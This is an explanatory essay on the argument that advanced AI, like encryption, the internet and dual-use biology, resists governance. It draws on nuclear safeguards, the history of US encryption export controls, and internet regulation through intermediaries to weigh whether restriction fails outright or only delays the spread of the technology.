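# The pessimistic case that advanced AI resists governance like software and cryptography

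## The claim and the terms it uses

Some analysts of technology policy argue that governments will not be able to restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as they restrict nuclear material. They point out that AI is largely software, so anyone with a copy can make another. Companies earn money by spreading it, armies want it, and inspectors cannot easily tell what a hall full of computers is doing. These analysts group AI with encryption, the internet and dual-use biology (a dual-use technology has both civilian and military, or beneficial and harmful, uses). Governments have controlled those technologies partly, temporarily or hardly at all.

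Others take the nuclear case as their model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay on the pessimistic side, gives as examples Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has called for a regulator on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has also pointed to the IAEA as a guide. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states do not turn their material to weapons.

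### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some policy writers also make danger part of the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) follows earlier work in applying "frontier AI" to highly capable models whose abilities could put public safety at severe risk. The plainer meaning is more useful here, because how dangerous a model is doesn't determine how hard it is to control.

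A developer makes a model by running a training program over a very large body of text, images or other data. The program adjusts a long list of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model does its tasks well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model without the data, the engineers or most of the money that went into training it.

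An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file containing its weights for anyone to download. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet, so the provider can limit how fast they use it and forbid malicious use in its terms. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, saw promise in hosting for this reason, but they also warned that outsiders might extract the underlying technology by sending the model many questions and studying the answers. Distillation is a similar technique that trains one model on the outputs of another so that the first acquires some of the second's abilities.

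Compute is the computing work that training or running a model takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Chips do this work, and because they are physical objects, people who hope to restrict AI look to them first.

Governing a technology here means limiting who may build, hold, transfer or use it, and having some means of enforcing the limit. An export control, for example, requires a seller to get a licence before sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign persons or countries. Enforcement usually needs verification, which is checking, by inspection or from a distance, whether a party keeps to what it agreed. Building, holding, transferring and using a technology are separate activities, and a government may control some better than others. It may be unable to stop people from keeping a file on a laptop but still able to jail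 them for using it to commit fraud.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, uses "failure" only for an outcome that people broadly consider adverse and that results from a breach of existing controls. The study counts the slow spread of nuclear weapons as a success, although ten states have acquired them, because dozens could have done so and President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Requiring AI rules to prevent every breach would therefore set a higher standard than nuclear rules have met.

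### Fissile material as the benchmark

The nuclear comparison is common enough to have its own literature. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that draw lessons for AI governance from the nuclear domain, and found 43. They cover the early years of the bomb, deterrence and arms races, international agencies and treaties, and safety rules for power plants. Because Hatz selected works that use the analogy, the count doesn't show what share of all writing on AI governance uses it, though Hatz judges that nuclear models appear dominant among proposals that deal with global catastrophe and international security. Not all of the works endorse the nuclear model. Most of the analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and Hatz defends the comparison partly because scholars learn something when they find that a nuclear method would fail for AI.

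Fissile material is enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Producing it takes a good deal of industry, because natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that must be concentrated for weapons, and plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. A state that wants a weapon must therefore use one of the routes described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*: mining, processing and enriching uranium, or irradiating uranium in a reactor and extracting plutonium from the spent fuel. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) say that weapons need uranium enriched to above 90 percent. They add that the materials give off unique signatures, so inspectors can detect the tiniest traces.

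Inspectors can also weigh nuclear material. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. It also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal weapon components, assuming the state had the necessary plants ready and had tested the process.

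| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, or uranium-233 | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months |
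| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The amounts allow for losses in manufacture. They also set the scope of inspection, because the agency wants to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more from a given plant during an accounting period. The conversion times determine how soon inspectors must detect a loss, which is much sooner for plutonium metal than for reactor-grade uranium. The agency stops tracking material once it has been consumed, is too dilute for any nuclear use or is practicably irrecoverable. When material goes abroad, responsibility passes to the state that receives it. In each of these cases, the original site has less material than before.

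The figures involve judgement and have critics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. Adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes it as already chronically underfunded. If a state could build a weapon from less than the official quantity, safeguards based on that quantity could miss a diversion large enough for a weapon. Still, inspectors can weigh the material and check it against an inventory and a threshold.

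A file of weights has almost none of these properties. Training it may take an enormous amount of compute, but copying it costs almost nothing. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts the owner's files will find none missing. Brundage and colleagues discussed chips that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off them without first deleting the original, so that authorities could cap the total number of such systems. Inspectors could then account for weights as they do for plutonium. In 2018 the group knew of no secure processors developed specifically for AI.

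### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the pessimistic case has six premises. They come from several authors, and few of those authors use every one.

1. People can copy AI, and it spreads.
2. The cost of reaching any given level of capability falls over time.
3. AI is central to commerce.
4. Armed forces prize it.
5. Limits on it are hard to verify.
6. Technologies with these features have resisted governance.

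Therefore advanced AI will resist governance too.

The premises about copying and falling cost concern supply. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that attackers may find computers or drones expensive but can get software and scientific findings far more easily, and that researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. An AI Frontiers essay adds that better algorithms and model designs can partly substitute for better chips. It also argues that if open models a step behind the best are good enough for most businesses, most criminals and most core military jobs, states have less reason to stockpile restricted chips, and a regime that restricts only the frontier is too narrow. The cost premise concerns the cost of a fixed level of ability, so it can hold even as the newest models become more expensive to train.

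Commercial and military interests both create demand for AI. Afina and Lewis contrast nuclear weapons with AI, which companies increasingly design for mass use in every part of society. Military demand is a problem because the same system serves both commercial and military purposes. Brundage and colleagues note that a drone that delivers packages need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. A limit would therefore need the consent of companies and defence ministries that would lose by it. Difficult verification makes this worse, because a government that cannot see whether its rival is complying has one more reason not to comply itself.

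The first five premises describe AI, and evidence can bear on each separately. The sixth generalises from a small number of historical cases. Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and identifies encryption as the only one without physical assets that authorities can control. That makes encryption the closest precedent, so the sixth premise depends heavily on how one interprets the US export controls on encryption, which the government largely dismantled in the years after 1996. Even if that history supports the premise, a few precedents can make the conclusion probable at most.

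### Three conclusions, and a preference that is none of them

"AI will resist governance" can mean at least three things, and writers slide between them.

The strongest reading is that no governance of AI will be effective, whether it covers building, holding, transferring or using AI. The premises give this reading little support. A regulator can refuse to approve a medical device no matter how many people have its software at home, and a bank that wants to keep its licence will obey rules on automated lending.

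A narrower reading is that no restriction on building or possessing the technology will last. On this reading, determined states, and eventually smaller groups, will get it, but governments will still be able to regulate what identifiable people and firms do with it. Copying, falling cost and poor verification bear directly on this claim, which fits the premises best. Even this claim is worrying if misuse of a single copy could do enormous harm, because rules on use deter only those who fear the penalty.

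Another claim is that possession of advanced AI will eventually spread, but that controls on chips or weights will delay this by months or years. The value of that delay depends on what a government does with it, which is a policy question that facts about software cannot settle.

All three are predictions, whereas the view that governments ought not to restrict AI is a preference. A person can want restriction and still expect it to fail. A joint statement that the software organisation Mozilla published in 2023, which Vermeer quotes, calls for openness, transparency and broad access as the way to reduce harm from AI. Someone could sign it and still believe that restriction would work.

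### Who holds which version

None of the writers considered here defends the boldest conclusion without qualification. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, comes closest. In *FROM THE PAGE*, an excerpt from *The Coming Wave*, his book with Michael Bhaskar, Suleyman (2025) defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment. He argues that the makers of a technology soon lose control of where it goes. Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and to help the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music; Nobel intended his explosives only for mines and railways. These examples show inventors failing to foresee how their inventions would be used, rather than governments failing to regulate that use. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, three-quarters of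 the book supports the thesis that containment is "not possible", though Suleyman repeatedly breaks off to give reasons why it must be possible. In the excerpt he says that choices made at the source can still shape outcomes.

Suleyman also sets a very high standard for containment. Wally Boston reports in his summary of the book, also titled *The Coming Wave*, that nuclear weapons are among the most contained technologies in history, yet the containment problem remains unsolved even for them because someone might still acquire or build one. RAND's study counts the history of governing nuclear weapons as a success, but by Suleyman's standard it is still an open problem. Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree partly because they define success differently.

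The case that cryptography is the right comparison for AI goes back to the 2018 report on malicious use, whose 26 authors came from universities, AI companies and civil-society groups. Brundage and colleagues note that both technologies run on general-purpose hardware, are immaterial, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. From this they infer that the default controls for AI might come to look like those that governments once applied to cryptography. They do not call cryptography AI's closest regulatory relative, and they present its history mainly as a warning, saying it may well be a path to avoid. They think that limiting the spread of a particular development would probably be difficult, and that limiting the spread of code would not fully succeed by itself, because compliance is never perfect and well-funded actors can resort to espionage. But they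 think a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable attackers. This is a mild form of the narrower conclusion about possession.

Afina and Lewis hold the claim more firmly. They write that AI's intangible nature would make it "difficult, if not impossible, to contain", especially as open-source AI grows, and that IAEA-style safeguards would not work. Yet most of their proposals are forms of governance. They suggest staged product launches with audits and risk assessments, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and an international body that would collect evidence as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. They also doubt the danger, finding no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk from AI as of June 2023. That doubt is a separate reason to avoid nuclear-style controls, and a reader could reject it and still accept what they say about containment.

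An essay in AI Frontiers states the claim about delay most clearly. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them. AI has no such ingredient, the essay argues. Chips come closest, but it treats the present concentration of chip-making as temporary and expects export controls to push buyers towards substitutes, so the controlling country gains only time. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, which leaves a regulator without one obvious threshold to defend. The essay explicitly denies that AI governance is doomed, and looks to standards bodies and sector regulators such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

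Vermeer's conclusion depends on how AI develops. If AI poses serious risks, needs large resources and depends on physical assets that authorities can monitor, elements of the nuclear model may suit it. If people can one day make dangerous models cheaply on ordinary computers, controlling the hardware may not be possible. In either case, Vermeer warns policymakers against any scheme that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

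The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor combine the prediction with the preference. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue for resilience, meaning defences spread across society, as the main answer to catastrophic risk, and they think that drastic measures to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, describes their position on nonproliferation as "infeasible and likely counterproductive". These are separate claims that need separate evidence. A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, supports the first by arguing that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. The same essay argues that governments that fail to invest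 in resilience may still be forced into extraordinary measures of this kind, which would be more onerous and less effective.

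## How export controls on encryption were imposed and dropped

The main precedent for the pessimistic case is the United States' attempt, from the 1970s to about 2000, to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. People who have studied the attempt still disagree about whether it failed.

Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure and a number called the key. Only someone with the right key can unscramble the message. Older systems required both parties to share a secret key in advance, which was easier for embassies and armies than for strangers. In the 1970s, academics removed this requirement by inventing public-key cryptography, in which each user publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another secret for unlocking them.

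The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government, work known as signals intelligence. Intercepted messages are of little use if the agency cannot read them. Vermeer writes that encryption had no meaningful commercial use before the 1970s, so keeping it inside government did almost no harm to businesses. Computer networks then gave banks, and later nearly everyone, a reason to want it.

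### From research limits to export limits

The NSA first tried to restrain research. *Stopping Science* (Banisar, 1999), by a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, gives a critic's account. In 1977 the NSA told Fred Weingarten, who ran computer research at the National Science Foundation, that federal law gave it complete control over cryptography. Weingarten consulted the foundation's lawyers and disputed this, and the NSA settled for reviewing the technical merits of grant proposals. In 1978 it used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which allows agencies to classify a patent application and forbid the inventor to discuss it, with penalties of $10,000 and two years in prison. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, a freelance researcher who planned to sell a voice scrambler for $100, made their secrecy orders public.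 The NSA withdrew the orders and called them mistakes.

The National Security Agency (NSA) warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a symposium on cryptography would break the arms-export rules. The press portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, tried persuasion instead. In the first public speech by any head of the agency, he warned that unrestrained public discussion of cryptography would seriously damage signals intelligence. The NSA then approached universities through the American Council on Education. The council's study group rejected restrictions on publication and recommended that researchers voluntarily show their work to the NSA.

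Vermeer dates this accommodation to 1979, Banisar dates the study group to 1983, and they assess the result differently. Vermeer credits the talks with a consensus that some national-security review was legitimate, and thinks this consensus explains the controls' early success. Banisar reports that by 1999 almost no cryptographers without ties to the NSA submitted papers for review. By the early 1990s, regulators were concentrating on the points where the technology crossed borders, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of the key escrow policy described below.

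Encryption had been on the United States Munitions List, alongside weapons, since 1954. The rules covered any equipment or software that could keep information secret, and "technical data" such as a written description of an algorithm. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which could refuse on very general grounds and take as long as it liked, and courts could not review its decisions. Americans could still sell and use any encryption at home.

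### Forty bits and fifty-six

The government loosened the controls in stages. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), by an expert committee of the National Research Council, is the fullest account from the time. By 1990 the government had moved products that only checked identity or detected tampering to the Commerce Department's lighter rules. It also let banks buy encryption of any strength for money transactions. In 1992 it agreed with the Software Publishers Association to allow mass-market software to be exported under the lighter rules if it used approved algorithms with 40-bit keys.

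A bit is a binary digit, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker without a better method must try them one at a time, called brute-force search, and on average finds the right one after trying half of them. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys per second. At that speed, the arithmetic is as follows.

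| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

Each extra bit doubles the work, so finding a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work as finding a 40-bit key. The student found the key in eight days. Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, had also taken eight days in the summer of 1995, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. His target was an order form that a customer would have sent to the browser company Netscape in "secure" mode. He remarked that many people had access to that much computing power.

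The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had introduced in the 1970s, used 56-bit keys. Finding a key that long was far beyond a student with one machine, but a determined organisation could do it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a special-purpose computer for less than $250,000 and found a DES key in under three days. The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit export limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Many outside observers concluded that the NSA would only allow the export of encryption it could easily break.

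### Key escrow and the retreat

By the time President Clinton took office in 1993, officials feared that encryption would put digital communications beyond the state's reach. They proposed key escrow, a system in which people could use strong encryption but a third party would hold a copy of the key and hand it over in response to a lawful request.

The Clipper chip, announced in 1993, built key escrow into telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. With both halves, investigators could recover the key to a conversation from a block of data that the chip attached to each call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check protecting this block was only 16 bits long. It had just 65,536 possible values, so a user could try bogus blocks until the chip accepted one, then talk securely without leaving investigators anything they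 could use. Manufacturers largely ignored the chip while much stronger encryption software spread around the world, and the government had abandoned Clipper by 1996.

For a while, the government kept escrow as a condition of export. In 1995 the administration offered to relax the rules for software with keys of up to 64 bits if the keys were "properly escrowed". In November 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods. Officials generally had 120 days to decide whether to allow exports of items on that list and could refuse only on specific grounds. Firms could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way of recovering keys by the end of 1998.

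In 1999 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products. New rules in 2000 allowed companies to export ordinary retail products with keys of any length after a classification review, and made an exception for publicly available source code (the human-readable text of a program). According to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories, the administration had also given up its push to control domestic encryption by the turn of the millennium. Some rules remain, including licences for military encryption and restrictions on exports to embargoed countries.

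### Why the controls gave way

The rules assumed that officials could separate a product from the knowledge of how to make it. That was hard to do with Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed working source code and, in American copies, came with a floppy disk containing the same code. When the engineer Philip Karn asked for a ruling, the State Department let him export the book but not the disk. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book. The National Research Council saw some logic in the decision, because typing gives an adversary another chance to make mistakes and a policy of denial works by adding obstacles. But it also concluded that the regime appeared "manifestly ridiculous" when pushed to an extreme.

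Free software caused more trouble for the export controls. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting e-mail, and gave it away. Someone else posted it on the internet, where people abroad could easily get copies, although Zimmermann had said that nobody should download or use it outside the United States. The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation, and Zimmermann responded by publishing the source code as a printed book, according to *From PGP to Mythos*, a June 2026 news article on the history of export controls. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

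In the Council's analysis, PGP was a national-security concern because of the number of people using it. Two copies abroad posed no plausible threat, but 20 million might. The rules did not mention the number of users, so officials had only the broad ban on export, and the meaning of "export" was unclear. The committee found no formal answer to the question of who had exported a program when an American put it on an American server and a foreigner downloaded it. A 1994 State Department letter suggested that posting a program would be acceptable if the file's name changed every few minutes and a notice reserved it for users in the United States and Canada.

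Critics of the controls also pointed to foreign suppliers. Trusted Information Systems, a computer-security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996 and judged the foreign ones comparable in quality to American ones. The Council's committee read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found weaknesses. One British product accepted a one-character key, and an Israeli one let users set the minimum key length at zero. Yet the committee had no reason to believe that American stand-alone encryption products were better on average. The main gap in foreign supply was in general-purpose software with encryption built in, such as word processors and office networks. A government study published in January 1996 found none from any foreign maker. Buyers could therefore get encryption from foreign suppliers if they looked for it, but probably would not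 get it just by buying office software.

Companies could also get round the rules legally. An American company could sell source code that contained no encryption to a foreign firm, which would add the encryption and sell the result. RSA Data Security, an American firm, announced a partnership with the Chinese government in which the government's scientists would develop new encryption software.

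### Lost sales and the courts

The companies restrained by the controls also had the most to gain from ending them. Over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and American vendors made about half of their sales to foreign customers. According to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, many companies exported weakened versions of their products or stayed out of foreign markets because of the controls. By the mid-1990s, experts were projecting billions of dollars in losses.

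The amount of business lost to the controls is much harder to estimate. The Software Publishers Association cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, while the Business Software Alliance estimated that $6–9 billion of revenue was at risk in the same year. Another industry group forecast that by 2000 more than $60 billion in sales of encryption products and the computer systems sold with them could be at risk. The National Research Council found the size of the affected market uncertain by a factor of more than 100. It accepted a floor of a few hundred million dollars a year, which it expected to grow but did not consider decisive for policy.

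Lost sales were hard to identify. A foreign customer that never invited an American firm to bid might have wanted to avoid the licensing delay, or might have thought American prices too high. Licensing figures didn't help much. Officials said they approved nearly all applications, but vendors replied that they didn't apply when preliminary talks had shown they would be refused. The committee did hear of specific losses. In one case, the NSA was willing to approve encryption for an American bank's branch in China, but the State Department held up the export over China's human-rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract. Vermeer finds "some evidence" of significant harm to the American software industry through lost market share. The 1996 study supports a more cautious conclusion, because it found that foreign vendors had not yet filled the gap left by American products and treated the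 loss of the market mainly as a future danger.

Although the National Research Council had no reliable estimate of what the controls cost, its report recommended that US policy promote the widespread use of cryptography while respecting the legitimate needs of law enforcement and intelligence. Vermeer sees the report as the start of the process that ended the old system.

Meanwhile Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, was challenging the rules in court. He had devised an encryption algorithm and wanted to publish it, discuss it at public meetings and distribute a program that used it. He sued in February 1995, arguing that requiring a licence for this violated the First Amendment because it was a prior restraint on speech, meaning that he needed the government's permission before he could publish. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel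 refused to dismiss the case and held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel, but the government loosened the rules before the case was finished. In 2003 a judge dismissed what remained and told Bernstein to return if the government made a "concrete threat". Another district court had dismissed Karn's constitutional challenge over the floppy disk less than a month before Patel's 1996 decision. *Bernstein v. United States* put pressure on the government, but it ended without a final judgment on whether the controls were constitutional. It therefore left an argument, but no settled rule, for the later dispute over whether model weights are protected speech.

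The government largely dropped the controls nine years after PGP began circulating, so the spread of such software alone can't explain the decision. The controls had worked by restraining large American companies whose products most of the world bought. Once electronic commerce made strong encryption valuable to those companies and their customers, the government was restricting the industry that gave it leverage.

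### What the controls did achieve

The National Research Council judged that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of cryptography worldwide. They limited foreign sales of American encryption products in a market that American firms dominated, and few foreign vendors offered integrated substitutes. Free programs from the internet did not fully replace the missing products, because they were less convenient than encryption built into everyday software and came with little support, and corporate buyers preferred established vendors. As a result, much of the world's traffic remained readable, and supporters of the controls pointed out that a significant fraction of what intelligence agencies intercepted was still unencrypted.

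The controls did much less against people determined to keep secrets. Major powers made their own cryptography, some of it unbreakable for all practical purposes, and did not need to buy it from American companies. Vermeer similarly concludes that the policy very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, perhaps the people who worried the security agencies most, could still get it.

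It is difficult to say how much the controls slowed the spread of encryption. Many people did not think about computer security, and encryption was not widely used even in the United States, where it was legal. But low American use does not show that the controls made little difference, because they weakened American products as well. Netscape offered a strong browser in shops and a 40-bit version for download, and since downloading was much easier, most Americans used the weak one. Microsoft received permission to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but many would not. Maintaining two versions of a product was expensive, so vendors tended to build one that would pass export review. The Federal Bureau of Investigation told the National Research Council that, without the controls, encryption products might well have spread faster and sold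 in greater numbers at home.

The export controls also affected products that the government did not want to weaken. Kerberos, a program for checking the identity of users on a network, had an optional feature for encrypting connections. Most sites offering it feared breaking the export rules, so they removed all the cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities. Smaller companies, which had no lawyers to deal with licensing, were the most likely to leave cryptography out entirely.

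### The export-grade ciphers that stayed behind

Some of the damage from the controls appeared only after they were dropped. The protocol that protects web connections, designed in the 1990s, let a browser and a server agree on an encryption method at the start of each session. To comply with American rules, its designers included "export-grade" options with deliberately weak keys, limiting the secret key that encrypted messages to 40 bits and the public keys used to set up the connection to 512 bits. Many programmers left these options in their software after 2000, when nobody needed them.

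In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks that exploited the weak encryption left over from export controls. FREAK ("Factoring RSA Export Keys") allowed an attacker positioned between a browser and a website to alter their opening messages so that the server offered a 512-bit RSA key. Because of a programming error, many browsers accepted this key although they had asked for a stronger one. The attacker could then work out the private key and read the traffic. Logjam did much the same to Diffie–Hellman, another common method of agreeing on keys, but exploited a flaw in the connection protocol rather than a programming error. Both attacks worked even when the user's software supported strong encryption, as long as the server still allowed the weak option.

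Vermeer adds the more recent case of TETRA, a radio standard that public-safety organisations use internationally. Researchers found vulnerabilities in it in 2023, and export-grade cryptography was again implicated. Any estimate of the delay's value has to include these harms, which fell mostly on ordinary users and public services years after the intelligence benefit had gone.

### Failure or delay

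*From PGP to Mythos* calls the campaign against encryption "perhaps history's most spectacular failure" of its kind. The episodes that support this reading are attempts to stop particular items. Officials failed to keep PGP in the country or Schneier's code off foreign computers, and the manufacturers they courted did not want Clipper. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* also describes the controls as increasingly ineffective by the early 1990s. The NSA lost a good deal of public trust as well, which Vermeer counts among the lasting harms.

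The other reading judges the policy by its purposes. According to the National Research Council, one of the two main purposes was to delay the spread of strong cryptography, and senior intelligence officials already accepted that their ability to intercept communications would decline in the long run. The other was to give the government a way to monitor and influence commercial products, which licensing also did. Banisar, a firm opponent of the policy, wrote in 1999 that the agencies had delayed widespread adoption "for over twenty years". Banisar had little reason to flatter the NSA but, as a campaigner, might have had reason to exaggerate the harm.

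Export controls seem to have delayed the ordinary use of strong encryption by several years, though the delay can't be measured exactly. The strongest evidence comes from mass-market software in the 1990s, when American vendors were ready to build in strong encryption but shipped 40-bit versions instead. An estimate of two decades is probably too high. The government tried to hold encryption back for roughly that long, but for much of that time few people outside banking would have used it anyway.

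Merely delaying the spread of encryption by several years could be valuable to an agency that collects foreign communications in bulk, because the agency could read messages sent unencrypted in the meantime. A delay would be far less valuable if the aim were to keep a dangerous capability from a few determined and well-resourced users, and the controls achieved little against such users at any stage.

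## The internet and dual-use biology as precedents

Encryption spread although the US government tried to hold it back, but the same government funded and encouraged the internet. The internet's history therefore shows how much control governments can recover over a network after leaving others to write its rules. It isn't evidence that governments fail when they try to stop a technology.

### How engineers came to write the rules

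The internet joins separately owned networks, which can exchange data because they follow the same protocols, published rules for how computers format, address and deliver messages. The two main protocols, TCP/IP, appeared in 1974. The US Department of Defense paid for the early research, but Vermeer writes that officials largely left researchers to decide how to develop the network and share their results. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation ran a national backbone and encouraged companies to build their own networks. It stopped funding the backbone in 1995 and left the infrastructure in private hands.

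Anyone may build equipment that follows a published protocol. The protocols come from bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an international group of engineers who circulate proposals openly for comment. A government that wanted a new feature in the common standard therefore had to persuade the engineers.

Wiretapping tested this arrangement. Telephone companies had long helped the police listen to calls, often because the law required it, and manufacturers built the necessary features into their equipment. When calls began to move onto the internet, engineers drafting an IETF standard for phone switches asked whether to support wiretapping too. According to IETF (2000), the organisation's policy statement on wiretapping, close to 500 people joined a mailing list to discuss the question, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Very few argued strongly for the features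 and many argued against them, but a sizable part of the audience abstained from the show of hands.

The IETF decided not to consider wiretapping requirements in its standards. It reasoned that laws differ between countries, so an international body was the wrong place to satisfy them. A wiretap must also work without alerting the sender, so a system with one built in can't guarantee anyone's privacy. The added complexity would create more security flaws, even when nobody was using the tap. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because its members disagreed. It thought the police could already do a good deal of wiretapping with ordinary network features if users didn't encrypt their messages, and it saw no engineering solution if they did.

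Vermeer describes the IETF as having denied a request from the US government. The IETF's own account begins with a question from its engineers, which makes the episode look less like a confrontation. The IETF refused to standardise wiretapping features, but network operators could still buy equipment that had them. Cisco, a large manufacturer, published its own design for lawful interception, with a note from the IETF's leaders referring readers to the earlier policy. Baker (2005), in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*, a mailing-list post, dates the design to October 2004. Fred Baker, who chaired the IETF at the time of the refusal, wrote the design with two others.

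### Control through intermediaries

In *Who Controls the Internet?*, Goldsmith and Wu (2006) argue that the internet remained subject to national law, although some early enthusiasts had expected it to escape altogether. Movius (2007), in a review of the book, summarises its main claim as being that governments still regulate the internet by coercing local intermediaries. These are the companies that people rely on to get online, find information or trade. Unlike a protocol, these companies have staff, equipment and bank accounts in particular countries, where courts can reach them.

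In the book's best-known case, a French judge ordered Yahoo to block people in France from Nazi material on its sites, using technology that estimates a visitor's location. Yahoo instead removed the material for everyone, including Americans, who had a legal right to see it. Movius objects that this is a poor example of technology helping a state enforce its law at its own borders, because Yahoo didn't use the location technology. But the case supports the broader claim about intermediaries, because one country's court changed what a foreign company offered worldwide.

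China has gone much further. Goldsmith and Wu describe a government trying to keep its network open enough for a fast-growing economy and closed enough to protect its monopoly on power. The internet's design made censorship somewhat easier. For instance, the Domain Name System turns a website's name into a numerical address, and a government that controls the system's answers can make a site hard to find. Vermeer suggests that a different original design might have made censorship harder.

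Technically skilled users can get around the Chinese controls. Goldsmith and Wu accept this but argue that controls "need not be perfect to be effective". Movius thinks they dismiss the point too quickly, because the people who evade censorship may matter a great deal to the balance of power. Mueller (2006), in *The New Cyber-Conservatism*, accused them of "premature triumphalism" on behalf of the nation-state. As with encryption, how much evasion matters depends on the government's aim. A government that wants most citizens to see approved news most of the time can tolerate some evasion.

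The internet therefore gives the pessimistic case less support than its reputation suggests. States have gained substantial control over what people can access and what companies may do online. They have had little control over the technology's spread, but the United States never seriously tried to stop it and had no obvious reason to. Vermeer notes that the internet's founders saw no overt threat to human safety or national security, whereas people have associated AI with such threats from the start.

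The more useful warning is about timing. Vermeer connects the internet's history with the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is new, its design is easy to change but its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time the harms are clear, too much depends on the design to change it easily. A government that waits for proof may still be able to regulate companies, but it will have to work with a system that other people designed for other purposes.

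### One fermenter, several products

Biology is a closer match for AI in terms of danger, and its dual-use problem is acute. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes under controlled conditions, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the surrounding plant may contain valuable trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

A genetic sequence is just as ambiguous, since one from a dangerous virus may help one laboratory develop a vaccine and another make a weapon. DNA carries instructions in a four-letter chemical code, so researchers can store a sequence as text and send it anywhere. The physical organisms also reproduce, so a thief needs only a tiny sample, and inspectors can't account for them by weight as they do for plutonium.

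The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention deals with dual use by defining the offence largely by purpose. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Research on dangerous microbes for medicine or defence remains legal. The definition doesn't go out of date as science advances, but it makes violations hard to prove, because an inspector who finds a microbe still has to establish what it is for.

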